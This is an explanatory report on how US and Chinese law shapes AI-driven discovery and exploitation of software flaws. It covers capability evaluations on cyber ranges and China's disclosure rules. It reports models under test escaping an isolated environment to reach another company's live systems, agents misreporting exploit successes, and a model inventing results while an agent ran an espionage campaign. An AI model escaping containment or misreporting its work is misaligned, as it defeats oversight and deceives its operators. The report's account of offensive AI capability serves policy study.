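# How National Laws Shape the Race for AI Cyber Capability

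## What is the race about, and where can law affect it?

Some errors in computer programs let a person make a system do what its owner did not allow. Security specialists call these errors vulnerabilities, or flaws. Someone who finds a flaw can get it repaired or use it to break in. For decades, only a fairly small number of people had the skill and patience to look for them.

AI models changed that in 2026. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that a new model from the US developer Anthropic had found thousands of apparently severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In October, OpenAI set AI agents to work on Linux, the operating-system core (or kernel) inside Android phones and much of the cloud. The agents found 948 separate flaws that each let an ordinary user take full control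 of a machine, at about $1,279 per flaw, according to *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Chinese models find flaws too. TechSpot (2026) credited GLM-5.3, from the company Z.ai, with helping to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects.

The race is over who gets to use this ability first, and for what. Attackers want flaws that nobody has repaired, and defenders want to repair those flaws before attackers use them. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, want to be good at both, and their laws govern much of what companies, researchers and agencies may do with a flaw once someone has found it. Unlike rivals in a missile race, these rivals run much of the same software. A Linux repair protects both a ministry in Beijing and a hospital in Ohio, provided each installs it. A government that keeps a Linux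 flaw secret to spy on the other side leaves its own hospitals open to anyone else who finds it.

### The life of a flaw

Copy Fail, a Linux flaw from the spring of 2026, shows the usual stages and most of what can go wrong in them.

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, suspected that the way Linux hands file data to its encryption code might hide errors that few people had looked for. According to Theori's own Xint team, the firm's AI tool then checked the whole encryption subsystem in about an hour, and the worst flaw it found was Copy Fail.

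At that moment Copy Fail was a zero-day, a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about, so no patch (a change to the product that removes the flaw) exists. Theori also had an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that makes use of a flaw. It was a Python script that turned an ordinary account on most Linux machines into an administrator's. An attacker would first have needed some other way onto the machine.

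On 23 March Lee reported the flaw privately to the Linux kernel's security team. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker in private and publishes only after a patch or an agreed delay. (Anthropic allows at most 90 days plus a further 45 for flaws it finds itself.) The kernel's maintainers added a patch on 1 April and Theori went public on 29 April, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*.

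The trouble came later, in getting the patch to users. Most people get Linux from distributors such as Red Hat or Ubuntu, who have to pick up each patch from the kernel's maintainers and ship it to their own users. Theori had sent the kernel team a working exploit along with its report, but James (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, learned from a post by Theori's Brian Pak that such details are not automatically passed on to distributors. Techzine reported that no one had notified the mailing list that distributors rely on for early warning when the kernel team quietly applied its patch.

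Sources disagree on whether the distributors had updates ready on 29 April. Xint wrote that the major builds were out, and CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* gives the same account. Tenable found that some major distributions had not yet shipped updates. Tenable's account seems more likely, because Tenable had no publication date to defend.

A patch protects only those who install it. By 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had listed Copy Fail as a flaw that attackers were already using. It gave civilian federal agencies until 15 May to patch, according to TechNadu's *CISA Warns of Severe CopyFail Linux Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation (CVE-2026-31431)*. That was 53 days after Lee's report. Hundreds of further exploit scripts surfaced within five days of publication, most of them apparently copies of Theori's.

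A patch can also increase the danger to owners who are slow to install it, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can find the flaw and attack machines that have not been updated. The finder of a second Linux flaw, Dirty Frag, had to rush out a disclosure because an outsider had already worked out the flaw from the silent patch. Carlini and colleagues tested an AI model on this kind of work by giving Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write an exploit for them succeeded.

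### Why the same discovery serves attack and defence

Defenders and attackers do the same work for most of the way. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes the stages of OpenAI's October run. One group of agents picked out the roughly 7% of the Linux kernel that matters for security and that low-privileged users can reach. A second group searched that code and found 2,308 possible flaws. Others tried to trigger each one on isolated machines and succeeded with 1,724. The pipeline then produced exploits for the most promising. Finally, agents wrote patches, and human researchers reviewed the results before reporting them. An attacker could run the same pipeline without the patching and review.

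Letting AI models search for flaws but not write exploits doesn't work very well either, because defenders use exploits too. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. From the source code, a standard protection seemed to make the flaw harmless, and Anthropic's researchers learned that the protection did not apply there only when the model wrote a working exploit. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for break-ins. Its skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, and Carlini and colleagues say the same gains improved both its patching and its exploits.

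The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem for policymakers a dual-use dilemma, because a safeguard that blocks too many security questions hampers the defenders who ask them. A law against the skill itself would also hamper defenders. Most of the rules that matter therefore concern what people do with a discovery, or who gets the tools to make one.

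### Who is involved

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai build the models and decide how to release them. They now also find software flaws themselves, on a scale that few security firms could previously match.

Security firms and independent researchers, such as Theori and Lee, look for flaws to earn a living or credit. Many work for bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws privately. Others sell what they find to less public buyers.

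Repairing a flaw usually depends on the software's makers, who range from Microsoft to unpaid volunteers and are under strain. The number of flaws fixed in each Linux kernel release stayed near 500 for several years, then climbed to nearly 2,000 in 2026. Someone has to read all the reports of flaws, because "discovery alone does not protect users", as OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) puts it.

State agencies work on both defence and attack. CISA defends networks, while intelligence services and military hackers want flaws they can use. Unpatched flaws are "like ammunition" to them, according to *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, The Record's interview with the researcher Dakota Cary. They spend millions of dollars on such flaws in a grey market. Some agencies do both jobs. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, protects the government's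 most sensitive networks and spies on foreign ones.

### Five points at which a rule can act

Between the first search and the final break-in (or the final repair) there are five places where a rule can change what happens.

1. Searching for flaws. Section 1030 of the US federal criminal code, the main American anti-hacking statute, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. A researcher can take apart a copy of Linux at home. Probing a bank's live server without the bank's permission is another matter.
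2. Telling others. China's 2021 vulnerability rules oblige companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.
3. Keeping a flaw secret. When a US agency holds a zero-day, an internal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides whether the government discloses it or keeps it for operations.
4. Supplying a model or tool. The US President signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under its voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
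5. Using an exploit. In section 4 of the same order, the President directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Not all of these are binding. Under section 3(c) of the order, the framework cannot be read as a licence requirement for new models. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for security flaws that the White House launched under the order in July, mainly coordinates reports and repairs and does not direct companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A voluntary channel can still matter a good deal if the big developers use it, but the government has little recourse if they stop.

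The rules are easier to compare if we separate disclosure constraints from access constraints. A disclosure constraint, such as China's reporting duty, governs who must, may or must not learn of a flaw. An access constraint governs who may use a given AI model, and a company can impose one without any law. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). The two kinds of constraint apply at different stages. An American researcher outside those 50 organisations could not use the model, but remained free to report any flaw found by other means. A Chinese researcher who has downloaded a strong model may find many flaws, and then face strict rules about whom to tell.

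Rules also differ in whether they bind private actors or a state's own agencies. China's reporting duty applies to companies, while the Vulnerabilities Equities Process applies only to US agencies. Section 1030 binds private hackers but exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work. So a country can be strict with its companies and lenient with its intelligence agencies, or the reverse. Calling one country "less constrained" than another means little without specifying which actors and which of the five points.

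### The defensive lead

A defensive lead is the length of time for which defenders can use an ability to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equal one. If defenders get a model on 1 March and attackers get one just as good on 1 July, the lead is four months, regardless of how many flaws the defenders fix in that time.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to create such a lead, so that defenders could start on the most important systems before similar models spread. Finding flaws had become fast, but checking and patching them still depended on the speed of human work. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found, partly because human experts checked reports before they went out.

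Law can affect both how long a lead lasts and how it is used. An access constraint may lengthen the lead by keeping a model from attackers for a while. A disclosure constraint that delays reports to a software maker leaves the maker less time to repair the flaw. How long a lead must be to make anyone safer depends on how quickly patches reach machines, and Copy Fail suggests that this can take weeks even for a widely known flaw.

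### What outsiders can see

The texts of laws and orders are mostly public, but the details of how they are applied often aren't. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The test's existence is public, but its questions and the threshold for passing are secret.

Published flaws are easy to count, and their number has risen steeply. Google's threat analysts found 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, The Hacker News reported. These figures exclude flaws that their finders keep secret. Attacks are even harder to count. Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 the year before, TechInformed reported. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a public patch, which is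 narrower than the usual meaning, and it warns that its data may not reflect all such exploitation. A count of detected attacks is also unlikely to include the most successful ones. In May 2026 Google announced the first attacker it had caught with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop, but there may have been earlier cases.

Developers publish tests of their own models, and outsiders can check some of the results. Anthropic posted cryptographic fingerprints of findings it could not yet reveal. Once it releases the documents, anyone can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that the company had those findings in April. Raw tallies from AI agents deserve more caution. In an early OpenAI run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the one assigned.

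Outsiders can see very little of how many zero-days each state holds, which ones it has used and against whom, or what its agencies do with early access to a model. Researchers have to infer these things from indirect, ambiguous signs. For example, in 2021 a Chinese public database of flaws in industrial control systems almost stopped publishing new entries. Cary could see the drop, but not whether the makers of those systems were still being told about their flaws some other way.

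## How capable are the competing AI systems, and how far apart are they?

Outsiders can test an AI model, although they cannot count a state's zero-days. They give the model a flawed program or a simulated company network and record how far it gets. In some tests it only has to find a flaw. In others it has to write an exploit for a known flaw, and in the most demanding it has to complete dozens of linked steps to take control of a whole network. China's best models look close to the American ones in some of these tests and far behind in others.

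### Mythos Preview

The current burst of policymaking began when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Logan Graham, who heads the company's frontier red team, called the model "extremely autonomous" and said it had the skills of an advanced security researcher, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

One of Anthropic's own tests gives a sense of how much harder it is to exploit a flaw than to find one. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points, places where a program takes in data from outside, and graded the resulting crashes on a five-tier scale. According to the results quoted in Pluralsight's *What is Claude Mythos?*, the model caused 595 crashes in the two mildest tiers, a handful in the next two, and ten in the top tier, where it took full control of what a fully patched program did next. A crash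 often reveals a flaw, but an attacker usually wants control, which the model achieved about once for every 60 mild crashes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran its own tests, including capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

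AISI also has cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. The most relevant, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

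As recently as 30 March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that no public model could complete a simulated attack on a company from end to end (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The best model got a little more than halfway, at a cost of about £65 per attempt. It still completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model had eighteen months earlier.

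The Last Ones is an easier target than a well-run company's network, because nobody defends it and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but declined to say whether it could attack strong ones. The model also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

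Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating because only a few dozen entries in the public catalogue of flaws credited the company and just one credited Project Glasswing, its limited-release programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. This is weak evidence so soon after the announcement, because Anthropic may wait up to 135 days before it publishes a flaw. Mozilla said the model had helped it find more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser, and it has little reason to inflate the number of flaws in its own product.

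*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and finds a real and large improvement in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws, but spending on the search had also surged, and an older model might have found more with a bigger budget.

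OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, became the second model to complete a full AISI network simulation, soon after Anthropic's. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI thinks the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

### The autumn models

By the end of 2026, The Last Ones was too easy for the leading models. AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, and the hardest so far is Zero Energy. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no route planted by the designers for the attacker to find. Its designers worked out in advance how someone might attack the network, put security controls in place and had the design reviewed, as they would for a real company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit a route on its own.

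In December, OpenAI's two strongest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, both took over a hardened network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included for comparison, failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In April, the best model in the world had taken over a weakly defended network three times in ten.

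AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make them refuse or block such work, so someone with an ordinary account should not get the same results. Thesis9 adds that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error probably explains little of the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol never finished, though it presumably had the same head start.

Zero Energy's lack of defenders is a bigger problem. In March the NCSC had found that models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. A security team might have caught Astra in the first hour or missed it entirely, and Zero Energy was not designed to show which.

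In July, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that it believed was isolated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often such attempts would succeed, but it shows that these models can get into real networks as well as simulated ones.

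In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous abilities. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

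Anthropic released its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cyber safeguards and is available to anyone. Mythos is available to organisations that apply for it.

Earlier versions in the series give a rough idea of its level. In June, Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing (LeoDex, *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*). In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. But AISI reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

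AISI's December report on Zero Energy covers only OpenAI's models, though AISI promises in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) to test other developers' models later. So the 12 clean runs do not show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The leading American models are closed-weight. The developer keeps the trained parameters, or weights, on its own machines, and customers use the model through a service that the developer can monitor or shut off. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. A comparison of American and Chinese models is therefore also largely a comparison of closed and open ones.

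AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made the most direct comparison when they jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 launched on 16 July 2026, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July.

For exploits, the testers used ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model receives each flaw and must turn it into an attack. According to TechInformed, it earns credit for 16 capabilities. The first is reaching the faulty code, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

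Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

The testers also ran The Last Ones. Kimi K3 finished it once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. Ten attempts is a small sample, but Kimi K3 also trailed in the average number of steps completed. The table compares these results with AISI's from April.

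| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | Completed runs | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | none reported | 24% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 | 32% |
| Best US models tested by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 76% |

Measured by average number of steps, Kimi K3 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. Kimi K3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview.

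These results were preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the two institutes could run, so they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability only on ExploitBench. Their estimates for the other models use many more tasks.

As with Zero Energy, the testers had switched off the safeguards on the US models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The figures therefore compare what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get them to do. A criminal may well prefer a downloaded model that finishes one network in ten to a stronger one whose safeguards block the attack. The figures are a better guide for a government that can get the US models without safeguards.

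Moonshot's model improved on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for cyber work in June. GLM-5.2 has been tested more thoroughly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested it on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones for specialists with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months before. On the network ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on the narrow tasks and further behind on the ranges.

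In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. The nonprofit SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the best American models on cyber tasks. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The Chinese models also cost less to run. AISI estimates from list prices that a full-length run on a network range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only against targets that DeepSeek can sometimes break, and it mostly couldn't break the hard ranges. On easier tasks, which DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus.

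In the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model never achieved code execution, while a frontier model achieved it half the time. This makes it hard to accept, at least for exploits, that freely available models have closed the gap with the frontier, as some observers had concluded from earlier results. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made that argument in June.

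The latest broad estimate, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* from October, puts open models six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, has that lag. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in general AI ability, so open models may be unusually weak at hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, may help to explain Kimi K3's shortfall.

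Progress is uneven, so a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, as it did in June. GLM-5.2 was then four months behind, level with the models of February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in April, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps it has seen. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would make the same jump.

By October they may have been making it. Mythos Preview was announced between mid-March and mid-April, six to seven months before Epoch AI's estimate. Two weeks after that estimate, Epoch AI published a more concrete result. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before the updated Firefox reaches users, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from the victim.

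In July, Kimi K3 achieved no code execution in Chrome's V8 engine. In October, an attacker could download a model that wrote working browser exploits. The two tests used different browsers and different starting information, so comparing them does not give a precise rate of progress.

### Why the gap depends on the test

AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on networks.

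The simplest reason a narrow test can understate the gap between two models is that errors multiply. Suppose a network attack has 32 steps and a model must get each one right. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time finishes the whole attack in about 52% of attempts (0.98^32), while one that succeeds 95% of the time finishes in only 19%. A narrow test would show these models three percentage points apart, and most people would call them equal. Real attacks are less strict, since a model can retry a failed step or find a way around it, but short tasks barely test the ability to recover from failure.

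In the security firm Irregular's tests on a set of long attacks, GLM-5.2 often got through reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation but did not solve a single challenge. Kimi K3 did better because it kept track of where it was and recovered from failed approaches, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. On a harder set, focused on finding and proving serious flaws, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

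Narrow tests also give away part of the answer. A tester who gives an AI system a small piece of code and says it contains a flaw has already done much of the searching. Even ExploitBench, which is hard, supplies the flaw, so the system doesn't have to find it.

A test stops separating models once they all do well on it. If a strong model scores 98% on an easy test and a weaker one scores 95%, the test can't show how much better the stronger one is. Anthropic later explained that when it released Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-writing was difficult enough to measure the model. ExploitBench, a harder test, appeared only after the April announcement.

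AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of what it was doing during a long job. The difference matters for forecasts because better software around the model could help a good deal with losing track, but not much with a lack of skill. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

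The narrow tests are more relevant to some users than to others. A software maker repairing its own code needs to find flaws and often needs exploits to confirm them, but it doesn't need to move through a hostile network. Skilled state hackers can take over wherever the model gets stuck, while an amateur needs a model that does the whole job. The advantage of the American models is therefore largest for attackers with little skill, the group that Anthropic and OpenAI try hardest to keep from using these models.

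### The claims of 360

Some Chinese capability is in systems that outsiders cannot download and test. The 360 Digital Security Group, part of Qihoo 360, one of China's largest cybersecurity companies, has built a system in which several AI agents search for flaws together. In the weeks around the Mythos announcement, the firm claimed that it had used AI to find close to 1,000 flaws in Windows, Microsoft Office, Android and other products, more than 50 of them of high severity. SecurityWeek reported that the system had also helped find about half of the flaws that 360 used to win the Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest.

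360's most striking claim is that its agent took only minutes to find a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. The firm also says it found a flaw in the Windows kernel, but Microsoft credits that discovery to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. 360 may have found the flaw independently, but the disputed credit is a reason for caution about the firm's other claimed finds, most of which outsiders cannot check.

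360 later raised its total to 3,432 flaws, found by a system called Tulongfeng. The Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%. The unconfirmed flaws aren't necessarily false, and a backlog is normal when machines find flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic's thousands of findings in April had the same problem, but AISI could run its own tests on Mythos Preview, so the evidence for Anthropic's model never depended on the count alone.

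Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies Chinese hacking, examined 360's claims and took them seriously but did not accept the comparison with Mythos. He thinks the system is closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up some stages of the search for flaws but does not run the whole search on its own. He also suspects that where 360's findings go matters more than how good its system is.

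The founder of 360 has admitted to a gap of 20–30%, but a percentage like this means little without a named test. In July, for example, Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by 40% on average network steps, 58% on ExploitBench scores and 100% on code execution.

### Borrowing the other side's model

A country's hackers can also use AI models built abroad. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it identified with high confidence as Chinese state-sponsored had used its commercial coding agent in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and humans stepped in at a few decision points. They call the campaign the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale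 outside a laboratory.

Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. All these figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing both that its models were powerful and that it could catch people who misused them. The campaign took place more than six months before Mythos Preview and used a much weaker model. A group that tried the same thing with a model of late 2026 would presumably do better if it got past the safeguards.

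Anthropic says the attackers were Chinese, and they used an American model. A six-month lag between Chinese and American models therefore doesn't set a Chinese agency back six months if it can get an account with an American company. Such an agency is limited by the company's ability to detect it and cut it off, as Anthropic did here. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, its campaign would have been less capable, but no developer could have seen it.

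## What does Chinese law demand of those who find flaws, and what does it encourage?

Chinese companies and researchers now have AI models that can find many serious flaws. The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities mostly determine what these companies and researchers may do with the flaws. Three Chinese government bodies issued the regulations in July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September that year.

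These rules require companies to report flaws in their own products to the government, but only encourage other finders to report. English-language accounts often wrongly describe them as requiring everyone in China to do so. The rules do restrict what other finders can do with a flaw, which makes reporting it to the government more attractive.

### Who has to report

Scott, Bracket and colleagues (2022), in *Dragon Tails*, print a machine translation of all sixteen articles. Article 2 covers three groups:

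- Makers (officially "network product providers") supply hardware or software.
- Network operators own or manage networks, or provide services over them. A bank that runs its own network counts.
- Finders discover, collect or publish flaws, whether as organisations or as individuals.

A large technology company can belong to all three groups.

Makers have the heaviest duties, most of them in Article 7. A maker that learns of a flaw in its product must check it at once and assess how much harm it could do. If the flaw is in a supplied component, the maker must tell the supplier immediately. Within two days it must also report the flaw to an online platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics and likely harm, but Article 7 does not require a working exploit. The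 maker must then repair the flaw promptly and tell users how to protect themselves.

MIIT shares what it receives with the police ministry and the national computer emergency centre, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). The paper traces some of that information onward to bodies with offensive missions.

Most patches take much longer than two days. The Linux kernel's maintainers needed nine days to patch Copy Fail, and that was fairly quick. So MIIT will often have a description of a flaw while every user of the product is still exposed.

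AI makes it harder to say when the two days begin. The duty starts when a maker discovers or learns of a flaw, but the text doesn't say whether the flaw must be confirmed first. Suppose a Chinese maker searched its own product the way OpenAI searched Linux in October, when agents flagged many possible flaws that they could not trigger. If a flagged flaw counts as a discovery, the maker would have to send MIIT thousands of reports within two days, and hundreds of them might be wrong. If only a confirmed flaw counts, the maker could delay its reports by confirming slowly. The text also sets no minimum severity, and Scott and colleagues doubted in 2022, before AI agents could do this kind of work, that MIIT could cope with the volume.

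Network operators have a lighter duty. Article 8 requires them to verify and repair flaws in their own systems but does not mention reporting them to MIIT. But Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, describes the two-day deadline as applying to operators too. This may reflect how officials apply the rules, or it may just be cautious advice.

### What finders may not do

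Article 9 restricts what finders can publish and whom they can tell.

A finder may not publish a flaw before the maker has offered a patch. A finder who thinks the public needs to know sooner must consult the maker and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which assess the case and publish the flaw themselves. Chinese researchers therefore can't credibly threaten to publish when a maker is slow or doesn't respond, which is the usual way of pressing it to act. Google's researchers, for example, normally give a maker 90 days and then publish whether or not a patch exists.

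Releasing exploit code is also legally risky. Article 9 forbids finders to publish or provide programs made specially to exploit flaws for activities that endanger network security. Cary and Del Rosso read this as a ban on publishing proof-of-concept code, which researchers use to show that a flaw is real. The wording leaves some room to argue that code written for defenders is allowed, but few researchers would want to be the first to test that argument. A Chinese firm that published a script like Theori's for Copy Fail would take a serious legal risk.

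A finder may not give an unpublished flaw to any overseas organisation or person except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai may therefore tell Microsoft about an unpublished flaw in Windows, but may not tell an American security firm or the US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

This could also affect which AI model a researcher uses, because pasting an unpublished flaw into a model hosted in the United States arguably gives it to an overseas organisation. Running a downloaded model on a machine in China avoids the problem.

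Finders also may not exaggerate a flaw's danger or publish details of flaws in networks that operators are running. When they do publish, they must include a fix or another way for users to protect themselves. During major national events, they need the Ministry of Public Security's consent to publish anything about flaws. Under Article 11, organisations that look for flaws must guard their findings against leaks.

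Some summaries make the rules sound stricter than they are. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes Article 4 as a ban on collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws, but Article 4 only bans doing so *illegally*. Without that word, it would outlaw almost all security research in China.

### Must anyone who finds a flaw report it?

ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* states that "anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government". The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Most Dangerous Precedent* (2021) makes the same claim. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and its report *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says the duty applies to both companies and researchers.

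Article 6 of China's vulnerability rules encourages finders to tell the maker, and Article 10 encourages them to tell MIIT's platform or one of three other government databases. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists reporting within two days as a legal obligation for makers, but lists reporting by other people and organisations only as encouraged.

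The rules penalize makers that fail to repair or report flaws, operators that fail to repair them, people who improperly collect or publish flaws, and people who exploit them. They set no penalty for a researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product and tells no one.

The claim is closer to the truth in practice. If a researcher tells a Chinese maker about a flaw, the maker must tell MIIT within two days, so the government gets the report anyway. The researcher can avoid this by keeping quiet, but then nobody repairs the flaw and the researcher gets neither credit nor a bounty.

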